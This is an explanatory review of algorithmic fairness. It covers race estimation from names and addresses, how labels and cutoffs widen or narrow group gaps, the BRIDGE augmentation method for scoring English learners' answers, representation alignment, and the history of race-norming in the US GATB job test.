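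In North Carolina the average error was about 22%, while the labels exceeded the summed probabilities for White voters by 4.5 points. The comparison is rough because the vendor's probabilities were not calibrated, but it suggests the worst case is far from typical. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with public data and a model whose probabilities were roughly calibrated for Black and White voters, the most likely label still undercounted Black voters.

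### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to skip the labels and count a group by adding up the probabilities, so a voter with a 60% chance of being Black adds 0.6 to the Black total. Dong and colleagues tested this on an earlier study of turnout by race and neighborhood income. With labels from BISG, turnout among Black voters wrongly appeared to fall below 10% in the richest areas. A model that also used information such as party, age and sex did better, but its labels still gave inaccurate results. Using that model's probabilities directly gave estimates that almost matched those from voters' own answers.

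Some tasks do need a label for each person, such as choosing who receives a campaign letter. Dong and colleagues compared several ways of producing them:

| Method in North Carolina | Correct labels | Labeled African-American (own answers: 22.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 84.4% | 16.3% |
| Most likely label, if at least 80% likely | 92.8% of those labeled | 8.0% of those labeled |
| Random label, drawn according to the probabilities | 77.6% | 19.0% |
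| Labels that match the summed probabilities | 84.1% | 19.0% |
| Labels that match them in every county | 83.4% | 19.0% |
| Labels that match voters' own answers in total | 84.1% | 22.7% |

Researchers often use the 80% requirement because the labels that remain are accurate. But the requirement leaves about a third of voters without a label and makes the undercount much worse, since few Black voters in the state have a name and address that point so clearly to their race.

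Under random assignment, a voter with a 60% chance of being Black is labeled Black 60% of the time. The totals then match the summed probabilities, apart from chance, but accuracy falls by almost 7 points. Random assignment also preserves the totals within any subgroup, even one nobody specified in advance, which may matter more than individual accuracy in some audits.

Joint optimization gets the same overall totals with far fewer mistakes by choosing everyone's labels together. It looks for the set of labels with the highest total probability among all sets that have the right number in each category. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, because most of the labels that change belong to people whose race was already uncertain. The mistakes are also spread more evenly. The share of voters with the wrong label falls from 42% to 36% among African-Americans and rises from 5% to 8% among Whites.

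Dong and colleagues prove that random assignment is always worse than a joint method if the probabilities are the best available. Random assignment will sometimes label a voter with a 10% chance of being Black as Black and a voter with a 60% chance as White. Swapping the two labels leaves the totals unchanged and makes both more likely to be right. A rule that considers each voter separately cannot make such swaps.

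Matching the totals reduced accuracy only slightly in North Carolina, but the loss can be larger elsewhere. On the public data, with the roughly calibrated model, matching reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 75.1%, and random assignment reduced it to 69.3%. When the probabilities are poor, matching can also make the group shares less accurate. This happened with two other models on the same data, which gave White voters probabilities that were too low. A vendor that has reliable population figures can match those instead.

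The last two remedies also work for loans, but a bank cannot keep the probabilities because it must approve or refuse each applicant. It could approve each applicant with a probability equal to their score. In the example with three scores, this would approve about 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, for an amplification of zero, but the bank should expect 520 mistakes and would refuse a tenth of the applicants who score 90%. Choosing the 600 and 400 jointly, as in the zero amplification row of the table, gives the same gap with 400 mistakes.

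### Disparities measured with estimated race

Labels also affect audits of decisions. US lenders generally may not collect borrowers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has used BISG to look for discrimination. If an auditor labels people by their most likely race, the measured gap can shrink even when the lender's behavior stays the same.

Chasalow and colleagues calculate by how much, for two groups in one area. They assume that the race probabilities are correct and that names do not affect the outcome once race and location are known:

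measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of group A's labels that are wrong − share of group B's labels that are wrong)

Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 20 points, but 15% of the people labelled as one group and 10% of those labelled as the other are mislabelled. An auditor using those labels will measure a gap of 15 points. If the groups' repayment rates differ by 16 points, the lender has widened that gap but will appear to have narrowed it.

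Keeping the probabilities does not always solve this problem. A common method weights each applicant's outcome by their probability of belonging to each group. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White, and the lender approves 60% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black applicants. Every applicant counts equally toward both groups, so the weighted approval rate is 50% for each and the gap disappears. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that weighting underestimates disparities when race is related to the outcome in ways that the probabilities miss. The same proofs show that labels based on a minimum probability can overestimate or underestimate disparities, depending on the minimum.

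Chasalow and colleagues therefore combine the probabilities with a statistical model of how the outcome depends on race and location. Auditors may also avoid labels to protect privacy. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that keeps race as probabilities because its privacy rules forbid assigning a race to any individual. The system's designers had to adapt their fairness measures, which normally require a definite group for each person.

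### A legal line between inherited and added gaps

US employment law can permit a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice meets a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that even if a company may use a score that relies on a factor that produces a gap, it is not clear whether the company may also apply a cutoff that widens the gap.

Their answer depends on how the gap arises. Suppose that 60% of the hiring company's male applicants and 50% of its female applicants have a PhD. Among applicants with a PhD, the company used to hire 72% of men and 70% of women. Among the rest, it hired 12% of men and 10% of women. Overall, it hired 48% of men and 40% of women. Of this 8-point gap, 2 points come directly from gender and 6 come from the difference in education. If the company now hires everyone with a score of at least 50%, it will hire exactly the people with PhDs, and the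 gap will be 10 points. The gap grows by only 2 points because the cutoff adds 4 points to the part that comes from education but removes the 2 points that came directly from gender.

Plecko and Bareinboim propose that a court or regulator should place each such pathway in one of three categories:

- **No business necessity.** Neither the score nor the cutoff may create a gap through this pathway.
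- **Weak business necessity.** The score may carry over the existing gap, but the cutoff may not change it.
- **Strong business necessity.** The score may carry over the existing gap, and the rule places no limit on what the cutoff adds.

If education were a weak necessity in the example, the company could keep the 6-point gap from education but not the extra 4 points. If it were a strong necessity, the company could keep all 10 points. "Weak" and "strong" describe the company's justification, so weak necessity restricts the company more.

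They apply the test to COMPAS data using an imaginary court that has accepted differences arising through factors such as age and prior offenses, but not differences that come directly from race. In the data, race had no statistically detectable direct effect on rearrest but did have a detectable one on the predictions, which would violate the court's ruling. The cutoff also contributed to the gaps through the accepted factors. Whether that contribution was lawful would depend on whether those factors were a weak or a strong necessity, which the court had not specified.

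The distinction is a proposal, and using it requires more than the statistics in an ordinary audit. Someone has to decide which factors race or gender influences, and the calculation assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts those relationships. It also uses the recorded outcome as the baseline. In the hiring example, that outcome is human managers' past decisions, so weak necessity could permit a gap that those managers created unfairly.

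Under weak necessity, a cutoff also may not narrow a gap. If a regulator applied weak necessity to every pathway and the score was accurate, the company's decisions would need zero bias amplification. This would rule out demographic parity whenever base rates differ, and full predictive parity unless prediction was perfect. A company that wanted full predictive parity would therefore have to show a strong necessity.

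## Two ways to train the gap down: adding examples and removing group information

A model can widen a gap while it learns, just as a cutoff can widen one after the model has produced its scores. Wang and colleagues try to prevent a model from doing this in school marking by adding training examples that the data lacks, so that it makes fewer mistakes about a small group. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more drastic change, which makes a model's internal features look the same for every group. That can remove the recorded gap as well as anything the model added to it.

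### Why good answers from English learners score too low

Eighth-grade students write short answers on the California Science Test, and human raters mark each one 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the preferred outcome. English learners write about 14% of the answers and rarely get a 2. Across the test's questions, the median share of their answers marked 2 is 3.76%, and the mean is 8.28%.

A model trained in the usual way minimizes its average error over all answers, so each group influences it in proportion to its size. High-scoring answers from learners make up less than 1% of the total. The model therefore learns to recognize good answers almost entirely from other students' work, and it may score their phrasing as well as their science. A learner who explains the science correctly in different words may then get a 1.

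*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a study of eleven AI-based ways of scoring physics answers. But the problem may be limited to small datasets. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one behind BRIDGE, studied the same California test in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*. They found no distortion when the training data had about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English language learners. With only about 200, balancing the training data between the groups overcorrected, pushing the gap in scores below the gap in the human marks.

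### Writing the missing answers

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, BRIDGE, generates high-scoring answers in the style of English learners:

1. It pairs a high-scoring answer from a student who is not an English learner with an answer from a learner.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the content of the high-scoring answer in the learner's style.
3. A small filter model, trained to tell students' answers from generated ones, estimates the probability that a student wrote the result. BRIDGE keeps the answer if this probability is above 60%.
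4. The answer joins the training data as a learner's answer with a mark of 2.

All of this assumes that content and style can be separated. As evidence, Wang and colleagues show that a simple classifier can distinguish learners' answers from other students' answers with the same mark. Given one answer from each group, it would pick out the learner's about 80% of the time. They attribute the difference to style, because the same mark should mean the same grasp of the science. With only three possible marks, though, two answers that both earn a 2 can differ in content.

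The filter checks only whether an answer looks real, not whether it deserves the top score of 2. If the rewriting loses part of the explanation, the model learns to give learners a 2 for incomplete answers.

Authentic style may also matter less than the design assumes. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, added generated essays to the training data of an essay-scoring system. Language models struggled to identify a writer's race from writing samples, but the generated essays could still reduce bias in the scores.

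### Results on five test questions

To imitate a small exam, Wang and colleagues took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained on only 1% of the usual training data. Each question had between 713 and 3,658 high-scoring answers from learners, so the reduced training data would contain roughly 5 to 26 of them. BRIDGE added 20 more. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding 20 held-back real answers, repeating existing answers, and having GPT-4o paraphrase existing answers. They trained the scoring model, a small 2018 language model called BERT, ten times for each method.

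The table gives the average bias amplification in percentage points, and the scoring accuracy without and with BRIDGE.

| Question | Nothing added | BRIDGE | Real answers | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Accuracy without, with BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.97 | −0.14 | +0.25 | +1.07 | +0.82 | 90.2%, 90.2% |
| 2 | +1.32 | +0.97 | +0.88 | +1.21 | +1.32 | 94.3%, 94.4% |
| 3 | +0.73 | +0.31 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.75 | 91.3%, 91.2% |
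| 4 | +1.56 | +1.70 | +1.70 | +2.00 | +2.23 | 88.7%, 88.9% |
| 5 | +1.35 | +0.50 | +1.31 | +1.19 | +1.42 | 91.5%, 91.4% |

Without added examples, the model widened the recorded gap on every question, by 3.4% to 9.0%. BRIDGE reduced the average amplification from 1.19 points to 0.67. Amplification remained above zero on four questions and ended slightly below zero on question 1, but that value is well within the variation between training runs. On question 4 amplification rose, and adding real answers raised it by the same amount. Either the shortage of examples was not the main problem on that question, or the change is noise.

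BRIDGE did better than real answers on questions 1, 3 and 5, though the advantage is large compared with the variation between runs only on question 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that BRIDGE's answers teach the model to separate content from style more directly than real ones do. The filter mattered most on question 3, where spot checks suggested that fewer of the generated answers were good. Without the filter, amplification was 0.71 points, hardly lower than with no added answers.

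The researchers rank the methods as if a lower value were always better, even below zero. On question 3, the original model widened the gap in average marks by 0.0032 marks, while BRIDGE narrowed it by 0.0037. BRIDGE's gap is slightly further from the gap in the human marks, but BRIDGE is ranked best. These amounts are trivial, though a large overcorrection would also count as better under the same ranking.

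Accuracy hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about whether BRIDGE corrected errors or added new ones. Learners write 14% of the answers, so correcting the marks on 1% of learners' answers would raise overall accuracy by about 0.14 points, less than the variation between runs. Amplification counts only net errors, so it would fall by the same amount if the model gave undeserved top marks to 1% of learners' answers. Wang and colleagues do not say which kind of error changed, and they do not report calibration or precision for each group. Their results are consistent with the idea that correcting excess errors helps both fairness and accuracy, but they show only that BRIDGE reduced amplification without a visible loss of accuracy.

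BRIDGE also does little to improve demographic parity. Even if it had removed all of the amplification, at least 92% of the gap in the model's top marks would have remained, because that much was already in the human marks.

### Making groups look alike inside the model

A neural network converts an application form or an X-ray into a list of numbers, called features, and then converts those into a score. A second model, called a probe, can often predict a person's sex or race from the features, even if the network was never given that information. Some developers worry that the network uses this information as a shortcut, and try to remove it from the features.

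Parikh and colleagues distinguish marginal alignment, which requires the features to have the same distribution in every group, from class-conditional alignment, which requires this only among people with the same recorded outcome.

Suppose the features of the 2,000 loan applicants sort them only into "strong" and "weak", and the bank lends to the strong ones. Marginal alignment requires the same number of strong applicants in each group, perhaps 500, so the bank's decisions satisfy demographic parity. Class-conditional alignment requires the share of repayers who are strong to be the same in both groups, and likewise the share of defaulters who are strong, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds. Demographic parity and equalized odds each conflict with calibration by group, so both kinds of alignment do too.

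### What alignment did to income, job and X-ray predictions

Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on seven prediction tasks. The Adult data records whether Americans earn more than $50,000, and the Dutch data whether people have a high-level occupation. Two use chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). In all four tasks, the groups are women and men, and women have the lower recorded rate.

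The main results come from an artificial condition in which the researchers deleted half of the women with a positive label, or half of their images, from both the training and the test data. In the Adult data, this lowered the women's base rate from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% for men. In the Dutch data, it fell from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% for men.

All gaps in the table are in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap measures how much error rates differ between groups. The calibration gap compares how far each group's average score is from its base rate. AUROC measures predictive power, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The researchers do not report bias amplification, but it equals the selection gap minus the base-rate gap.

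| Data (base-rate gap) | Training | Selection gap | Amplification | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (25) | Standard | 40 | +15 | 28 | 2 | 0.89 |
| | Marginal | 4 | −21 | 40 | 23 | 0.79 |
| | Class-conditional | 17 | −8 | 8 | 15 | 0.86 |
| Dutch (42) | Standard | 30 | −12 | 5 | 22 | 0.90 |
| | Marginal | 1 | −41 | 31 | 44 | 0.71 |
| | Class-conditional | 27 | −15 | 3 | 23 | 0.89 |
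| Edema (10) | Standard | 15 | +5 | 10 | 1 | 0.84 |
| | Marginal | 1 | −9 | 5 | 10 | 0.83 |
| | Class-conditional | 5 | −5 | 2 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly (8) | Standard | 13 | +5 | 9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| | Marginal | 1 | −7 | 5 | 7 | 0.84 |
| | Class-conditional | 4 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 0.84 |

Marginal alignment came close to demographic parity on every task, and its calibration gap nearly equaled the base-rate gap, as expected from the arithmetic of average scores. The artificial condition widens the calibration gap, but the gap also appears without it. At the natural Dutch base rates, which differ by 30 points, marginal alignment left a calibration gap of 31 points.

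Better engineering could recover some of the lost accuracy, but not the calibration. On the Dutch data, accuracy fell from 82% to 64%, although a classifier satisfying parity could reach about 79%, averaged over the two groups, when their base rates differ by 42 points. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score instead of all the features, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while near-parity and the 44-point calibration gap stayed the same.

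Class-conditional alignment reduced accuracy much less and nearly equalized error rates. It failed on a fifth dataset, about violent crime in American communities, where the equalized-odds gap grew from 20 to 28 points, but the smaller group had fewer than 80 rows. Class-conditional alignment was also more robust to changes in base rates. The researchers trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with a large gap in base rates. With marginal alignment, the selection gap rose from 2 to 19 points, so the models no longer met demographic parity. With class-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed at 3 to 5 points.

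Alignment has a drawback because a label such as "has edema" covers both mild and severe cases. If women with edema tend to have more severe cases than men, alignment must give a severely ill woman the same features as a less ill man. A doctor could then no longer judge severity from the features in the same way for women and men.

### A calibration slope of 0.06

The calibration gap measures only whether a group's average score is right. Parikh and colleagues also calculated a calibration slope for each group to check whether positive outcomes become more common as scores rise. A slope of 1 is ideal and means the odds of a positive outcome rise as fast as the scores imply. At a slope of 0, people with high scores are no more likely to have a positive outcome than people with low scores.

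Under marginal alignment, the slope for women, the low-prevalence group in the Adult data, fell from 0.96 to 0.06. A score of 50% implies nine times the odds that a score of 10% does, but with a slope of 0.06 the actual odds are only about 14% higher. The score had become almost useless for telling which women earned more than $50,000. On average, it was 12 percentage points too high for women and 11 too low for men.

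Marginal alignment controls how many women have each combination of features, but not which women have them. This may be why the slope could collapse even though the groups' distributions matched. Class-conditional alignment returned the slopes to about their original values, but average scores were still wrong.

The slope fell less for women in the Dutch data, from 0.98 to 0.51, and for women in the edema task it fell only from 0.98 to 0.88. The Adult result came from data in which just 6% of women were labeled positive, so its larger drop should not be taken as typical of marginal alignment.

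### Amplification that comes from the cutoff

These results suggest that removing amplification can damage calibration even when amplification doesn't fall below zero. The standard edema model amplified the gap by about 5 points, but its scores were almost perfectly calibrated. The gap widened when the scores were turned into decisions, as it did with the hiring company's 50% cutoff. Alignment narrows such a gap by distorting scores that were already well calibrated.

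The cost appears gradually as marginal alignment gets stronger:

| Strength of alignment (edema) | Selection gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.1 |

The calibration gap grows at every step, while the equalized-odds gap shrinks and then grows again. Equalized odds requires a selection gap somewhat smaller than the 10.4-point base-rate gap. The standard model's selection gap was too wide, and full alignment made it too narrow. This explains why marginal alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap on both X-ray tasks, a result that seems to contradict the theory. Marginal alignment also reduced the equalized-odds gap on the COMPAS data, from 15 to 11 points.

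A developer can sometimes remove amplification without retraining the model, by moving the cutoff. Parikh and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximize the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which for the standard Adult model meant selecting everyone with a score above about 22%. Raising that cutoff to 50% reduces the selection gap from 40 to 24 points, so amplification falls from +15 to about −1. Accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, and the scores stay as well calibrated as before, but the equalized-odds gap grows from 28 to 39 points.

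The Dutch data is a different kind of exception, because the standard model had a calibration gap of 22 points before any alignment. This is probably because the model had too little information about sex. The researchers had deleted positive labels only for women, and a model that cannot distinguish women from men cannot learn that the women's rate has dropped. A probe could recover sex much more reliably from the standard Adult model's features, which include family relationship, and that model was well calibrated. Information about the group can therefore keep a score accurate for both groups.

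A smaller gap also doesn't prove that a method has removed group information. Parikh and colleagues tried adversarial training, which penalizes a network when a second model can guess the group from its features. On edema, it cut the selection gap from 15 to 7 points, but probes could still identify sex almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95). They suspect that earlier successes with such methods came from failing to remove the information as intended.

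### How much signal group-blind features can keep

A developer might want both kinds of alignment, so that any decision based on the features has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, such features cannot predict anything, just as a lender that equalizes both rates can only approve loans by lottery.

Removing only part of the group information leaves some predictive signal, measured as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. As with the bank's decisions, unfairness must be at least this signal times the base-rate gap. Unfairness here is the selection gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps. A signal of 0.3 means at least 6.0 points of unfairness in Matsui Smola and Smola's version of the Adult data, where the base-rate gap is 19.9 points, and at least 2.6 points in a California census dataset,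 where the gap is 8.6 points.

This limit is a straight line, and simple rules can reach it. The bank's equalized odds rule has a selection gap of 12 points and a signal of 0.6. If the bank refused a random half of applicants without considering their applications and applied the rule to the rest, it would approve 280 applicants in group A and 220 in group B. The selection gap would halve to 6 points, and the signal would halve to 0.3, because the bank would approve 40% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. This is the best possible trade-off by the paper's measure, but few banks would want it. Above the highest signal possible with equal error rates, the frontier bends below the line, and extra signal comes only from the group whose outcomes are easier to predict.

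Matsui Smola and Smola tested three methods that try to learn group-blind features. In most of the results, these methods gave up much more fairness than their signal required. A better approach was to leave the features alone, train an ordinary score, and choose a randomized cutoff for each group. At the highest signal with equal error rates, this produced 9% more unfairness than the minimum on new Adult data and less than 1% more on the California data. On COMPAS the excess was 87%, but the test was too weak to rule out chance.

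This approach changes only the decisions, so it does not damage the calibration of the underlying score. But it requires the decision-maker to know each person's group and apply a different cutoff to each group, which the law may forbid.

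## Group-based score conversion in a US job test

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service openly applied different standards to different groups. The agency, part of the Department of Labor, supports state offices that refer job seekers to employers. It converted test scores by race so that each group had about the same chance of a referral, even though the groups' average scores and job ratings differed. By design, this put bias amplification well below zero.

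### One raw score, three percentiles

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measures cognitive, perceptual and physical coordination skills. For decades, state offices used versions of it to screen out low-scoring applicants for about 450 occupations. In 1981 the service began encouraging states to rank applicants by score for all jobs instead, according to a notice reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999).

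Each applicant received five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. The office then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly White and Asian). It put everyone on one list and referred people from the top. In a family that includes many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th, according to Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*.

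If local applicants resembled the national samples behind the percentiles, the office referred the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Bias amplification then equaled the negative of any gap in job performance between the groups. Employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' race or the size of the adjustment.

Forty states had introduced the system in at least one office by 1989, according to *The VG-GATB Program*, from the National Academies. Most of these offices added it to their old procedures instead of replacing them.

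### The Justice Department's objection

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the service that the conversions were illegal. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes the dispute. Reynolds argued that the Constitution allowed racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy serious discrimination by a particular employer. The service converted scores whether or not an employer had discriminated. He also cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, under which employers need not give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance.

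The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, pointed out that the Supreme Court had allowed employers to voluntarily adopt race-conscious plans. One appeals court had approved adding 250 points to every minority candidate's score, based on evidence that a promotion exam underpredicted their performance. But other appeals courts had rejected adjustments, and the Employment Service was not the employer.

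The service agreed to stop expanding the system while a National Research Council committee reviewed it. The challenge shocked some employers, who had understood that the conversions would protect them from discrimination suits.

### What a weak test does to a gap

In its 1989 report, the committee measured the test's validity, which is the correlation between scores and job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* puts the average validity at .30 after statistical corrections, with about 90% of the jobs studied between .20 and .40. At .30, someone at the 84th percentile on the test has a 62% chance of being an above-average worker, compared with 38% for someone at the 16th percentile.

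The test predicted ratings less well for Black workers. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compares 72 studies that each included at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The average uncorrected correlation between scores and ratings was .12 for Black workers and .19 for nonminority workers. But a single prediction formula for everyone was more likely to overestimate Black workers' ratings than to underestimate them. By the usual professional standard, the test was therefore not biased against them, though the committee warned that the ratings themselves might be biased.

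The committee compared referral rules using a correlation of .2 between test scores and job performance, and an average minority score .9 standard deviations below the majority's. If scores predict performance equally well in both groups, the expected gap in performance is .2 × .9, or .18 standard deviations. Ranking applicants by raw score bases referrals on the larger gap in test scores.

Suppose an office refers 20% of majority applicants, and success means performing as well as the best 20% of majority applicants. Under the committee's assumptions, about 15% of minority applicants would succeed, so the base-rate gap is about 5 percentage points. The referral rates in the table are the committee's, except in the second row, which applies the same assumptions to a rule the committee did not test.

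| Referral rule | Minority applicants referred | Amplification (points) | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | +11 | .22 |
| In proportion to success | 15% | 0 | .21 |
| Performance-based adjustment | 19% | −4 | .20 |
| Within-group percentile | 20% | −5 | .20 |

Ranking by raw score more than triples the gap, even though a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Full predictive parity similarly widened the gap in the loan example.

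The performance-based adjustment is the committee's own variant. It gives equally good workers from each group the same distribution of scores, by adding to each minority score

(1 − *r*²) × *m*

where *r* is the test's correlation with performance and *m* is the gap in average scores. The performance gap is *r* × *m*, and it accounts for only *r* × (*r* × *m*) of the score gap. The rest remains even among people who perform equally well. At a correlation of .3 the formula adds 91% of the gap, so it hardly differs from the percentile conversion. With a perfect test it would add nothing.

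Both adjustments reduced the correlation from .22 to .20. The National Academies committee considered this loss small, and judged that raw-score ranking harms minority applicants "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance. The loss is larger if an employer has 10 or 20 candidates for each opening, or if the test overpredicts minority performance. In the committee's second scenario, which assumed such overprediction, the percentile conversion reduced the correlation from .23 to .18.

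### Ninety-one White carpenters and 45 Black carpenters

The committee illustrated the problem with a study of working carpenters. It used arbitrary cutoffs to divide them into good and poor workers, and into those who passed and failed the test. Gottfredson later estimated what would happen if Black carpenters' scores rose enough to give good workers of both races about the same chance of passing. The table is calculated from the two sets of counts.

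| Measure | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers (base rate) | 78% | 36% | 36% |
| Passed the test (selection rate) | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| Good workers who passed | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| Poor workers who passed | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| Good workers among those who passed | 87% | 62% | 45% |
| Good workers among those who failed | 50% | 25% | 14% |

With raw scores, half of the good Black carpenters failed, compared with 15% of the good White carpenters. The committee wanted to correct this unfairness. But 38% of the Black carpenters who passed were poor workers, compared with 13% of the White carpenters who passed. A passing score was therefore less reliable for Black carpenters, and by this standard the test was unfair to White carpenters.

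The adjustment lowers bias amplification from about +4 points to −36. It nearly equalizes good workers' chances of passing, but more than half of the Black carpenters who pass are now poor workers. These figures come from one small study of people who already had the job, so they illustrate how the measures conflict but not how large the effects were across the program.

The conversion also changed what a reported score meant. The committee calculated that, at a validity of .3, a person at the 50th percentile of their own group had a 40% chance of being an above-average worker if they were Black, 44% if Hispanic and 50% otherwise. It therefore proposed giving employers both the within-group percentile, with the group named, and the chance of above-average performance.

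The committee recommended keeping score adjustments for Black and Hispanic applicants. It also suggested studying a compromise in which an office would refer everyone who ranked high enough on either raw or converted scores. In its example, an employer with two openings asks for four candidates. Raw scores would select three White applicants and one Black applicant, and converted scores would select one White applicant and three Black applicants. The compromise would refer all six people on these two lists, three from each group, so nobody would lose a referral, and the employer would choose which of them to hire for the two jobs.

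### From recommendation to ban

Many personnel researchers objected. Gottfredson argued that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. She wrote that every unbiased but imperfect test would fail the committee's fairness standard whenever the groups' scores differed. She also argued that the remedy did not match the problem, because prediction errors hurt able people with low scores in every group, while the adjustment went to all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. Because offices referred people from the top of the list, the Black and Hispanic applicants with relatively high scores benefited first.

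She also cited later research that found the committee had understated the test's validity. A more valid test justifies a smaller adjustment. At a correlation of .5, the committee's formula would add 75% of the score gap instead of 91%, and full percentile conversion would overcorrect.

According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would create quotas, accepted a ban on score adjustment. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars changing the results of employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, whether by adjusting scores or by using different cutoffs. The U.S. Department of Labor ended the conversions in December 1991 but let states keep using the test.

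### Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of a fair test

The dispute drew on two older definitions of fair testing. One came from the psychologist T. Anne Cleary, who in 1968 called a test biased if predictions from a common regression line were consistently too high or too low for one group. Her standard is close to score calibration by group, because it requires people with the same score to have the same expected performance, whatever their group. It is slightly weaker, since a straight line can be right on average for a group but wrong over part of the score range. Like calibration, it does not limit the gap in selection rates between groups.

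Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that an employer should select from each group in proportion to the share who would succeed. In the carpenter study, 69 White workers passed and 71 were good workers, which is a ratio of 0.97. Applying the same ratio to the 16 good Black workers gives 15 or 16 passes, compared with 13 on raw scores and 31 after Gottfredson's adjustment. Under Thorndike's rule, the selection gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by the common ratio, so amplification is zero when the ratio is one, and deliberately making amplification negative goes further than he proposed.

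Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick objected in 1976 that Thorndike's rule, and others like it, contradict themselves when restated in terms of rejection. Suppose the bank in the loan example can make only 500 loans. Group A has 600 repayers and group B has 400, so Thorndike's rule gives them 300 and 200 loans. But it seems just as fair to refuse people in proportion to the number who would default, which is 400 in group A and 600 in group B. The bank must refuse 1,500 people, so it would refuse 600 from group A and 900 from group B, leaving 400 loans for group A and 100 for group B. The two versions agree only if the bank makes exactly 1,000 loans, which is the total number of repayers.

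The committee's standard has the same difficulty. The adjustment that gives good workers an equal chance of passing across groups generally differs from the one that gives poor workers an equal chance of failing. Petersen and Novick wanted decision-makers to assign a value to each kind of correct decision and mistake, then choose the rule with the best expected result.

One reply is that the two versions protect different people, so a decision-maker can have a reason to choose between them. An employment office may care more about able people who miss out on a job than about rejecting weak workers at equal rates across groups. Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole, also writing in 1976, described the underlying conflict as one between treating people with the same prediction equally and giving equal opportunity to people who would succeed. The reply answers the charge of incoherence but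 concedes Petersen and Novick's main point, that the choice depends on values that cannot be derived from the formula.

### Why a chosen gap needs separate cutoffs

With a fixed score and a fixed number of openings, a single cutoff produces only one selection gap, so an employer that wants a particular negative amplification generally has to treat equal scores differently by group. Adding 10 points to one group's scores is the same as lowering its cutoff by 10 points, and a percentile conversion makes such an adjustment at every level of the scale. The alternative is to use a proxy for group membership, such as neighborhood or school, to favor people who resemble the group with the lower selection rate.

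Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) compare these two approaches in *Fairness May Backfire*. They study the rules that minimize the harm from mistakes while keeping the gap between groups in selection rate, or in one of the error rates, within a limit.

When the rule can use group membership, the cutoff always rises for the group with the higher selection rate and falls for the other. The first group's selection rate therefore cannot increase, and the second's cannot decrease. Precision rises in the first group, since fewer people are selected and they are more likely to succeed. It falls in the second because the extra people selected are less likely to succeed than those already selected.

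When the rule cannot use group membership, both groups can be worse off. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B have long work histories. In both groups, 60% of applicants with long work histories would repay, compared with 20% of the rest. If the lender considers wrongly approving an applicant as bad as wrongly rejecting one, it approves only those with long work histories, which is 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

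Now suppose the lender must halve the 30-point gap without using group membership. The best it can do is refuse a random half of the people with long work histories, so approvals fall to 25% in group A and 10% in group B. Yang and colleagues call the people in group B who lose their loans "masked candidates", because their applications look more typical of group A. To close the gap completely, the lender would have to refuse everybody. If it could use group membership, it could halve the gap by refusing 150 people in group A, and nobody in group B would lose a loan.

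Approvals can also rise in both groups. If 90% of people with long work histories would repay and 48% of the others would, approving half of the others as well halves the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Approvals then rise to 75% in group A and 60% in group B.

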